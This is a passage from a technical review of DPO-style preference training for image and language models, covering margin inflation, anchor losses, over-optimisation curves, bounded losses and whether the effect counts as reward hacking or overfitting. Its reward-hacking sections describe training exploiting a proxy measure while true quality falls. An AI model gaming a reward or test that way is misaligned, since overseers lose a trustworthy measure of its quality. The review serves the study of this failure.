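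On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary Diffusion-DPO improved on the original model, and SDPO improved on it much more. DPO-Positive, which penalises a falling chosen likelihood, scored between the two, with an ImageReward score of 0.37. But supervised fine-tuning did about as well as SDPO. With μ at 0.9, SDPO gives the rejected image at most a tenth of the weight the formula would otherwise allow, so much of its gain may come from imitating the chosen images. Imitation can't be the whole explanation on SDXL, a larger model, where supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores and SDPO raised them, though SDPO barely improved on ordinary Diffusion-DPO there. For FLUX.1-dev, λ was typically about 0.1 and there is no supervised run to compare with, so we can't tell how much the rejected images contributed.

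All these scores are automatic. PickScore, also used in the paper, comes from the same project as the preference pairs that trained the two Stable Diffusion models, so it could favour models trained on those pairs. Fu and colleagues also explored values of μ on one of their test sets of prompts. The GenEval result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a model of people's taste.

### Anchor losses

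Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open image generator with 8 billion parameters, calls this failure reward hacking. Because squared error has no upper limit, the model can widen the margin by greatly increasing its error on the rejected images, which often makes its internal representations collapse. ERNIE-Image uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction from noise towards the image, or the reverse) instead of the noise. The margin has the same form, with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

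Baidu adds two "anchor losses", which penalise the policy's error on each image separately:

loss = −log σ(m) + 0.35 e₊ + 0.15 e₋.

Because beta is 0.05, the DPO term pushes the rejected error up with a strength of βσ(−m), which is always below 0.05, while the anchor pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. If the printed formula matches the code, a larger error on the rejected image never lowers the loss, at any margin. Training lowers both errors and at the start puts about three times as much weight on the chosen image as on the rejected one. The margin can then widen only if the chosen image improves faster than the rejected one.

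That removes the incentive for this kind of inflation, but it also leaves little of the original contrast between the images. Du and colleagues keep more of it. They add a penalty on the chosen image's error alone, and by default its weight matches that of DPO's own push on that image. The penalty therefore fades as the margin widens, unlike a likelihood term with a fixed weight. At the start of training, the relative weights on the two errors are:

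| Method | Chosen image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 1 | −1 |
| Reg-DPO | 1 | −0.5 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 1 | between −1 and 0 |
| ERNIE-Image | 1 | +0.33 |

Training lowers the error when the weight is positive and raises it when the weight is negative. Another option is to cap the rejected term, as Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *PrefPI* when they used Diffusion-DPO as a baseline for training robots.

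The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Du and colleagues report that Reg-DPO beat standard DPO in both human and automatic ratings, and that increasing the penalty helped up to roughly the default weight. However, they built pairs by labelling real videos as chosen and generated ones as rejected, so the model could learn to recognise the source, as with the pairs in which Gemma's answer always won. Baidu's report does not compare training with and without the anchors. Baidu also reports that a strong base model needs only a few DPO steps, and stopping that early could prevent much of the damage by itself.

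### When the margin itself is a poor estimate

A diffusion model's margin is an approximation, unlike a language model's, which is exact. The denoising error gives a lower bound on an image's log-probability. The margin adds two of these bounds and subtracts two others, so it can be above or below the true margin.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) tested how much this matters in a diffusion model that generates crystal structures. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues point out that the bound applies to the loss, not the margin, and that the surrogate depends on which noise the software draws. For crystals, the part of the error for atomic positions also has no meaningful absolute scale.

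One test started with 2,714 pairs of crystals labelled by a numerical score. A known share of the labels was reversed at random, and the margins were then used to try to recover that share. One version of the test used a surrogate margin from a single denoising step, and the other used an exact margin from a separate reward network, whose scores define a reweighted version of the original generator.

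| Labels reversed | Estimate from the exact margin | Estimate from the surrogate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

The surrogate's estimates were too high by 18 to 21 percentage points. Even when every label was correct, it marked 193 pairs as more than 95% likely to be reversed, while the exact margin put no pair above 50%. The two margins were computed for different trained models, so some of the gap may reflect how well each model fitted the labels. The test also used crystals, and the bias could be larger or smaller for images.

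A misleading margin in an image generator may therefore be partly due to how it is measured. When both errors rise, as they did in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the true probability of the chosen images may fall by less than the errors suggest, or not at all. This can't explain the collapse of FLUX.1-dev, because its scores came from the images it generated. Averaging the margin over many noise draws would make it vary less, but it would still be calculated from bounds instead of true log-probabilities.

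## Does a wider margin go with a better language model?

Several groups have compared the reward margin, or a related measure such as reward accuracy, with the quality of what the trained language model writes. In some experiments, both improved at first, then quality fell while the margin or related measure kept improving. In others, models with wider margins also wrote better answers.

### Over-optimisation in summarisation models

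Rafailov and colleagues did the founding work in their 2024 paper on over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta at each size. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, at four checkpoints during one epoch of training and again at its end.

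Each beta sets a KL budget, which is looser when beta is smaller. Under all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell as the divergence grew further. The pattern was similar with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and with Anthropic's HH dataset.

The decline often began early in training. With loose KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about 25% of the first epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. This decline began before the models had seen the whole dataset once, so repeated passes over the same pairs can't explain it.

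The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences than the others and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than the other losses did at the same beta. IPO may have done better because it penalises margins that overshoot its finite target. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − m), also stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin m reaches 1, but it doesn't penalise overshooting, and SLiC performed much like DPO.

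Rafailov and colleagues fitted a formula to these curves that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had earlier found for RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is quality (in this case the win rate), and α and β are fitted constants. This β is not the beta in DPO's loss. R is easiest to read as the gain over the starting model, since it is zero when d is zero. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

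The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, and under that curve the gain would disappear at only 4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The data are therefore better evidence that a model improves and then deteriorates than for any forecast of how fast it deteriorates.

The paper doesn't plot win rates against the margin itself. The closest measure it uses is the loss, which under DPO is low when most margins are wide. Neither the loss nor reward accuracy had much relation to the win rate under DPO or SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation between reward accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models scored higher on both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

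The correlation can be near zero even if the win rate rises and then falls as the loss decreases. One checkpoint before the peak and another after it can have the same win rate and very different losses. So the result shows that a developer can't pick the best checkpoint by its loss, but margins and quality may still be related.

### Raising the target margin

SimPO allows a more direct test, because a developer can raise its target margin γ without changing anything else. Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with a range of targets. As the target increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs rose, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, so a developer who chose the target by held-out reward accuracy would have set it too high. A higher target also spread the reward margins over a wider range and made the chosen outputs less likely on average, an effect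 called likelihood displacement.

The initial rise could be substantial, however. The table compares a target of zero with the tuned one.

| | Target of 0 | Tuned target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, AlpacaEval 2 | 16.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B base, Arena-Hard | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, Arena-Hard | 20.5 | 21.0 |

The instruction-tuned model gained much less. It was stronger to begin with, and it trained on pairs of its own answers, so either difference could be the reason.

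*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* describes a similar split between ranking stored outputs and writing new ones. It tests several ways of setting each pair's target margin when training Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. One uses the pair's score gap. Another compares pairs, so that a pair with a stronger preference should get a larger margin than a pair with a weaker one. Since each target is then another pair's margin, targets can grow without limit and make the loss explode, so the method clips them at a maximum.

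| How the loss uses preference strength | Held-out reward accuracy | Correlation of margin with score gap | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (plain DPO) | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Target of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Target equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| No target, but more weight on pairs with large score gaps | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Comparisons that use every pair equally often | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
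| Comparisons between random pairs | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The model with by far the highest reward accuracy wrote worse answers than two models that were eight or nine points less accurate. It had gained accuracy on pairs with small score gaps and lost some on pairs with large ones. Reward accuracy counts all pairs equally, so it can rise when a model gets many more pairs right where the difference is trivial, but a few more wrong where the difference is important.

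The judge in the last column is a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time. AlpacaEval 2 gives some independent support. The random-pairs model had a length-corrected win rate of 14.2%, compared with 11.0% to 12.4% for the others.

### A negative correlation across values of beta

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.91 between the reward margin and a logical reasoning score in LLaMA-2-7B, so wider margins tended to go with lower scores. The score comes from three short tests. Each compares the model's log-probability per token for a correct and an incorrect answer, and a positive score means the model favours the correct one.

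Pollanen trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of beta, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 4. The correlation is therefore across 13 separate runs, not within a single run as the margin grows.

Mistral's results were mixed. Its margin correlated at −0.70 with the score for following output formats, −0.64 with the score for handling negation, and +0.27 with the logic score. The format correlation depends heavily on the run with the smallest beta, the only one to score above zero, at 4.44. Without that run, the correlation is about −0.57. The paper gives no correlations for Qwen, whose scores changed gradually with beta.

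These figures are also hard to interpret because the reward margin includes beta as a factor. The table shows some of the Mistral runs. Its third column divides the margin by beta, which leaves the change in log-odds between the two outputs.

| Beta | Reward margin | Margin divided by beta | Logic score | Negation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | −0.40 | 4.25 |
| 0.002 | 3.8 | 1,900 | −0.64 | 5.12 |
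| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 | +0.16 | 3.61 |
| 0.012 | 4.5 | 375 | +0.15 | 3.67 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 250 | −0.02 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | −0.38 | 2.02 |

If the reported margin includes beta, as it usually does, the run with the widest margin is also the one whose log-odds changed least. In DPO's derivation, a larger beta holds the policy closer to the reference model, whereas Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure on the model. The negative correlations could then mean that models that moved less from their starting point scored lower. That would be a reason not to compare margins across betas, but it wouldn't be margin inflation.

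The correlation of −0.91 shows that the two numbers consistently moved in opposite directions, but it doesn't measure how far the logic score moved. Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic profile as flat, and the score stayed negative even in extra runs with a learning rate four times higher.

Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, peaked at a beta of 0.02, where the logic score had already passed its peak. The paper describes the logic scores there as strongly negative, but its table gives −0.02. GSM8K is probably the better measure of reasoning because it has 1,319 test problems, compared with three logic probes. The margin at the GSM8K peak was 5.0, in the middle of the range, so choosing the run with the widest margin would have missed the best model on either measure.

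A final experiment tested whether the damage from a higher beta lasts. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 had an average logic score of −0.12 over five seeds, compared with +0.29 for models trained only for 200 steps at 0.01. Pollanen concludes that the higher beta did lasting harm. But the experiment didn't include a run of 400 steps at 0.01, so the longer training could also explain the lower score.

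### When wider margins came with better answers

In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) tried to widen margins, and they report that their models improved. They trained four small models on about 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and made three changes to DPO. They filtered out pairs that looked mislabelled or ambiguous, based on how the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities behaved in a trial run. They put pairs with wide gaps and pairs with narrow gaps in each batch. They also added a term to the loss that pushes each pair's gap above the median.

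GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The win rates below are corrected for length.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 54.0 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| With the margin-widening term | 55.0 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| With filtering | 56.1 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| With mixed batches | 56.4 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 |
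| With all three | 59.8 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 61.3 |

The full method improved all four models by more than five points. But when used alone, the term that directly widens margins contributed the least in every column. It changed raw win rates by −0.2 to +2.0 points, and each win rate has a stated uncertainty of about 1.75 points.

The Pairwise Margin Amplification term is also weaker than its name suggests. It has the form λσ((median − gap)/125), with λ set to 2, so the size of its gradient with respect to the gap is at most 0.004. The DPO loss's gradient starts at 0.05 if beta is 0.1. The added term matters mainly once DPO's gradient has become small, and its own gradient also shrinks on pairs whose gap is far above the median.

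Ru and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 3 on the smallest Llama model. As λ increased, the margins kept widening and accuracy on preference pairs kept improving, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2. Ru and colleagues suggest that a larger λ makes the added term outweigh DPO's loss. Their paper argues for wider margins, but its win rate rises and then falls as SimPO's does.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the other favourable result in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, where they got wider margins by removing data. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model on each half with DPO, and computes each model's loss on the other half. They repeat this three times and average the losses for each pair. On UltraFeedback, they then train the final model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to most difficult.

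| | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO also produced larger reward margins and higher reward accuracy on test pairs than ordinary DPO. Its benchmark gains are large, but the DPO figures come from Meng and colleagues' paper, so the two methods were not trained in the same pipeline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers, and raw win rates rose more than those corrected for length.

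The way Selective DPO chooses pairs helps to explain its wider margins. It keeps pairs with a low DPO loss under a model trained on other pairs, which means that model already gives them a wide margin. The preferences it keeps are therefore consistent with the rest of the dataset, so a model trained on them gets fewer conflicting signals. This would widen margins on new pairs and make the preferences easier to learn. It would also keep pairs whose winner can be predicted by a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, which may be why the trained model writes longer answers.

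The discarded pairs were not simply mislabelled. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of another dataset, performance still dropped once training reached those pairs. They argue that such pairs are too difficult for a model of that size to learn.

### What separates these results

The experiments don't support trusting wide margins on held-out pairs while distrusting them on training pairs. Selective DPO's wider margins were on test pairs, and so was the rise in reward accuracy that accompanied worse answers in the SimPO experiment.

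Model size doesn't determine whether a wider margin goes with a better model either. Larger models resisted over-optimisation better in the summarisation experiments, but Ru and colleagues got their gains from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The cause of a wider margin seems to matter more than its size. Raising the target, weighting the margin term more heavily and training for longer all optimise more strongly on the same data. In the experiments that tried several strengths, this helped up to a point and then hurt. Selective DPO and the most effective parts of Ru and colleagues' method changed the data instead, and margins and answers improved together. But removing too much data also hurts. Ru and colleagues' win rate peaked when they filtered out 10% of the pairs.

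A separate experiment shows how much depends on the labels when the loss stays the same. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DPO on GSM8K questions that it had answered correctly in every sample. Both answers in each pair were therefore right, and the label marked the one with the higher quality score. Accuracy on the GSM8K test depended on the source of that score:

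| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 67.8% |
| Random choice | 67.7% |
| The model's own judgement | 69.3% |
| The model's certainty about each token | 71.2% |
| A stronger model, Qwen3-30B | 75.5% |

Hiss and colleagues don't report how wide the margins became, but even the model trained on random labels could have widened them by memorising the pairs.

Evidence from large models is limited. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters for lack of computing power. Gao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, which could use about 81% of a dataset before the difficult pairs started to make it worse, compared with 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model. They scored those models with a separate reward model and reported no margins for them. The result suggests that larger models can use more of the data, but it doesn't show whether their margins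 are a better guide to quality.

### Does limiting the margin help?

If unlimited margins were a major cause of poor models, losses that limit the margin should do reliably better than DPO. The broadest comparison, in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), covers plain DPO and 19 other losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with five runs of each. All 100 runs used the same data and code and were tested on GSM8K.

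No alternative reliably beat DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, but its gain over DPO was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring lower at 38.2%.

Five of the alternatives (IPO, cDPO, Cal-DPO, SPPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's) limit the margin in some way. None was reliably better than plain DPO, so the unlimited margin was probably not what held DPO back in this setting.

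That conclusion has limits. Li reports the benchmark scores but not the margins, so we don't know whether DPO's margins became very wide or whether the bounded losses kept theirs narrow. Training was short, used a low learning rate, and raised accuracy well above the starting model's 31.2%, so there may have been little over-optimisation to prevent. DPO's score also varied so much between runs that a variant would have needed a gain of roughly six points to count as significant. Li later found a bug that made training ignore its random seeds, so the five runs of each method may not have been independent. After fixing it, Li repeated the experiment for five of the methods, and their ranking did not change.

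GSM8K scores also depend on how a model formats its answer. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% when a correct answer counted anywhere in the text, and 10.7% when it counted only in the expected format. So a gain or loss on the strict score may reflect a change in formatting much more than a change in mathematical ability.

SimPO's poor result is weak evidence about target margins in general. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a target of 0.5, so the average log-probability per token had to differ by 5 between the two answers before the margin reached its target. Meng and colleagues' recommended settings require a difference of only 0.2 to 0.75. Still, SimPO came first in Li's tests at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8%, so the unusual beta can't fully explain the poor result.

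There is more evidence about IPO than about any other bounded loss. The first four rows below come from Meng and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, and the last three come from Li's comparison across model sizes.

| Model | Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 26.8 | 20.3 |
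| Llama-3-8B base | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.9 | 81.4 |

IPO loses in five of the seven rows. Its finite target doesn't seem to be an advantage when the developer has already tuned DPO.

Label smoothing gives a similar result. As one of their baselines, Gao and colleagues trained with DPO on the assumption that each label has a 0.6 probability of being right. The loss then stops rewarding a wider margin at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which is very narrow. Yet the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary DPO's for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. If DPO's extra margin beyond 0.4 had done much harm or good, the win rates should have differed more.

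These results are compatible with the humps in the summarisation experiments. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately included betas that let the policy move too far, and IPO's limit on the margin helped at those settings. A developer who tunes beta and the learning rate on a benchmark will tend to choose a run near the top of the hump, where there is little over-optimisation for such a limit to prevent.

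## Is this reward hacking, overfitting or a badly chosen objective?

Researchers explain margin inflation in different ways, each implying a different remedy. Baidu's report on ERNIE-Image calls it reward hacking, which suggests that training exploits a flawed measure. Overfitting would mean that the model has memorised its training pairs. DPO's loss may also be the wrong thing to minimise, even with perfect data.

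### The case for reward hacking

Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in 2022. Training optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. The reward margin meets this definition if we treat it as the proxy, because policy 2 in the earlier three-answer example had a wider margin than the reference model but lower average quality.

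Almost any proxy meets the definition, though. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every policy is possible, a proxy reward fails to meet it only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant.

The resemblance to RLHF is a better argument for calling this reward hacking. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell. The win rates of DPO models rise and then fall in a similar way.

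Even so, Rafailov and colleagues, who found those humps, call reward hacking "not well-defined" for DPO and similar methods. In RLHF, the reward model is a separate network, so we can ask whether the policy has found outputs that this network scores too highly. In DPO, the policy itself defines the implicit reward. The average implicit reward of the policy's own outputs is

average of β log(π/π₀) over outputs from π = β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

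A policy's average implicit reward on its own samples is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises as the policy moves away in any direction, good or bad. RLHF's objective subtracts the same quantity, so it is zero for every policy when computed with that policy's own implicit reward. Each policy is also the best one for its own implicit reward, so it can't improve the objective by exploiting that reward further.

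The formal definition also assumes a fixed proxy, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, whereas the implicit reward changes at every training step. They still count reward bias substitution as a type of reward hacking, including in DPO.

These objections apply to the implicit reward as a proxy, but not to the margin on stored pairs, which can rise while quality falls. "Reward hacking" is therefore a fair name for the outcome, though it can mislead about the cause. Rafailov and colleagues note that researchers largely attribute over-optimisation in RLHF to reward models scoring unfamiliar outputs. DPO doesn't score new outputs during training, and its loss doesn't determine how likely they become.

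### The held-out test for overfitting

An overfitted model does well on its training data but worse on new data from the same source. One test for this is to compute the margin on held-out pairs. If the margin grows only on the training pairs, the model has probably memorised them. If it also grows on held-out pairs while the win rate falls, memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the evidence above points to the second case. In the SimPO experiment, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising after the win rate had started to fall. In the summarisation experiments, the decline often began within the first epoch, when every pair is still new to the model, so the margin on each batch before the model updates on it is effectively a held-out margin.

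Overfitting still contributes in other cases, such as data with flipped labels, where DPO's margins were about four times wider than the labels justified. The held-out test is also less reliable when the data contain very few comparisons of some outputs, because a held-out set from the same source will contain very few of them too.

### When one misleading label is enough

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace reward hacking to such rarely compared outputs. With few comparisons, chance has a large effect on which output appears better. They describe two ways this can go wrong:

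- **Type I reward hacking:** a poor output wins a comparison by luck, and training makes it too likely.
- **Type II reward hacking:** a good output loses a comparison by bad luck, and training makes the model worse than it was at the start.

Their example has three possible outputs, X, Y and Z. Each output has its own θ, a number between 0 and 1 that training can adjust, and the policy gives the output a probability proportional to e^θ. Each of the dataset's N comparisons is between X and Z with probability 1/N, and between X and Y otherwise.

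The chance that the dataset contains exactly one comparison of X with Z is at least 1/e, or 37%. If the true rewards of X and Z differ by 1, the worse one wins that comparison 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. So there is roughly a 10% chance that the dataset contains a single, misleading label for Z, however large N is.

The table shows what DPO then does. In both rows, the starting policy is already the best one possible within the limits on θ.

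| | True rewards of X, Y, Z | Starting policy | Policy after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 33% each | 0.84 to 0.67 |
| Type II | 0, 0, 1 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 33% each | 0.58 to 0.33 |

To give DPO the best chance, Rashidinejad and Tian fix θ for X and Y at the correct values, so training only has to find θ for Z. In the Type I row, θ for Z starts at 0. The only label involving Z marks it as chosen over X, and the margin on that pair is β times θ. DPO's loss falls as this margin widens, so training pushes θ to its limit of 1. In the Type II row, the label marks Z as rejected, and training pushes θ from 1 down to 0. In both cases, the margin on the misleading pair grows from 0 to β, the margin between X and Y stays at 0, and the average reward drops.

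Each policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.1, so a policy can have either problem while staying close to the reference model.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can all fail in both ways. Their Type I proof for IPO uses a variant in which the starting policy is uniform and only X is good. Training raises the policy's average reward from 0.33 to 0.42, while the best possible policy gets 0.58. So Type I reward hacking can also mean a smaller improvement than the data allowed.

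The proof for DPO with a likelihood term covers only the Type II failure. The extra term makes the model imitate the chosen outputs, almost all of which are X or Y. This draws probability away from Z, which helps if Z is bad but makes the model worse if Z is good.

Although it is called reward hacking, this is close to ordinary overfitting. In the Type II example, Z would win 73% of new comparisons with X, so their average margin would be about −0.46β. But a held-out set of 1,000 pairs from a source with N = 1,000 would contain only about one such comparison, which would barely change the set's average margin.

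### POWER-DL and its gains

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, has a part for each type of failure. The first part, POWER, guards against Type I by looking for a policy that does well even under a pessimistic reward that still fits the data. It also favours policies that spread their probability more evenly. After some algebra, the practical version of the loss is

−log σ(β[a₊ − a₋ + 1/L₊ − 1/L₋]) − ηβa₊,

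where a₊ and a₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected outputs, L₊ and L₋ are their lengths, and η (eta) sets the weight of the last term. This is much like SimPO with a likelihood term. In the Type I example, POWER finds the best policy once N is large enough for the chosen η. In the Type II example it fails just as DPO does.

The "DL" stands for dynamic labels, which guard against Type II by letting each pair's label fade during training. Suppose that all the labels for a pair agree. Let d be the difference in θ between the chosen and rejected outputs, so that σ(d) is the policy's own preference for the chosen one. The label l starts at 1, and in a simplified version of the training process, the two change as follows:

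dd/dt = αμ(l − σ(d)),  dl/dt = −γ(l − σ(d)).

Here α is the learning rate, μ is the share of all comparisons that involve this pair, and γ is the rate at which the label l fades. Training on the pair stops when l equals σ(d). Dividing one equation by the other shows that d changes by αμ/γ for each unit that l falls. Since l can fall by at most 1, d can change by at most αμ/γ. For a pair that makes up a tiny share of the data, d therefore stays near its starting value, while the policy can still learn the preferences in common pairs.

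In a language dataset, most pairs occur only once, so μ is no longer a simple count. The protection then depends on how updates from similar pairs affect each other, and Rashidinejad and Tian leave the theory for that case to future work.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B with prompts from two datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). The "base" runs used existing answers, and the "instruct" runs used answers sampled from the starting model. Each table cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

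| | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5 / 10.0 | 25.4 / 13.7 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9 / 29.6 | 43.2 / 32.6 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5 / 13.3 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2 / 38.4 | 43.2 / 26.8 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

The headline gains over DPO, 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, come from the first row. In the other rows, POWER-DL gained about 3 to 6 points. Dynamic labels account for 1 to 4 points of the improvement in each setting.

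The largest gain came on a small dataset of answers from other sources, where one would expect poor coverage of many outputs. But POWER-DL also differs from DPO in ways unrelated to coverage, such as dividing by length. SimPO also divides by length, and it achieved about half of the 13-point gain. The benchmark scores therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from resisting misleading labels.

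### A lower loss with a lower win rate

With enough labels for every pair of outputs, chance errors would disappear. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that even then, DPO's loss could improve while the win rate falls.

One paper starts from two requirements for any evaluation based on preference data. If a model always writes the same output, its score should rise with the probability that people prefer that output to a competitor's. When outputs vary, each comparison should count in proportion to how often it would occur. The paper proves that only win rates, including versions that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability, meet both requirements. Reward accuracy on stored pairs and the average margin don't meet both, because they give a pair the same weight even if the model would almost never write either output.

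One of their examples has three outputs: best, middling and worst. The reference model writes only the first two, and all the preference pairs come from its outputs. Suppose it writes the best output 60% of the time and the middling one 40%, and people prefer best to middling 75% of the time and middling to worst 95% of the time. Suppose also that beta is 1 and the number of labels is unlimited.

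A policy might write the best output 9% of the time, the middling one 2% and the worst one 89%. The odds of best against middling have tripled, from 1.5 to 4.5, which gives a margin of log 3. That margin exactly matches a 75% preference, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.562, the lowest any policy can reach. But the policy wins only about 9% of comparisons with the reference model, down from 50%.

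Memorisation and noisy labels can't explain this failure. The objective from which DPO is derived would have prevented it, because its KL penalty is infinite when the policy produces something that the reference model never does. DPO's loss doesn't include that penalty directly and depends only on the two outputs in each pair.

Zhang and Ranganath then ask whether fresh data would solve the problem. In their next examples, each comparison pits a new output from the current policy against one from the starting model, with the exact preference probabilities. People prefer best to middling 90% of the time, middling to worst 60%, and best to worst about 93%. The losses, win rates and KL divergences below are recalculated from these probabilities. (For policies E and F, the paper prints 0.51 and 0.78 as the losses, but these are the win rates.)

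| | Best | Middling | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| Policy E | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% | 0.02 |
| Policy F | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% | 1.52 |
| Policy G | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.588 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Policy H | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.638 | 71% | 0.86 |

Policy F wins far more often than policy E but has a much higher loss. F has almost stopped writing the middling output, so its implicit reward wrongly ranks that output far below the worst one. The loss penalises this error heavily, but the error hardly affects users, who mostly get the best output.

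DPO is meant to favour policies that stay close to the starting model, which could justify its preference for policy E but not for policy G over policy H. G has the lower loss, yet it wins less often than H and has moved slightly further from the starting model. The differences between G and H are small, however. In these examples, the damage from relying on stored outputs is much larger than the damage that remains with fresh ones.

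Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe DPO as maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model. DPO therefore favours the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, but that policy can still produce poor text. The objective can also fail if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Preferences follow it exactly in Zhang and Ranganath's numerical examples, so that isn't the problem there.

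Zhang and Ranganath conclude that objectives that match the win rate are better in theory but harder to optimise. They trained Pythia-2.8B with RLHF and related methods that optimise a form of win rate directly. Across their settings, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate on test prompts, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found little relation for DPO. But RLHF fell well short of the win rate expected in theory, even when the exact judge replaced the learned reward model. On one dataset, win rates ranged from 34% to 70% depending on the settings.

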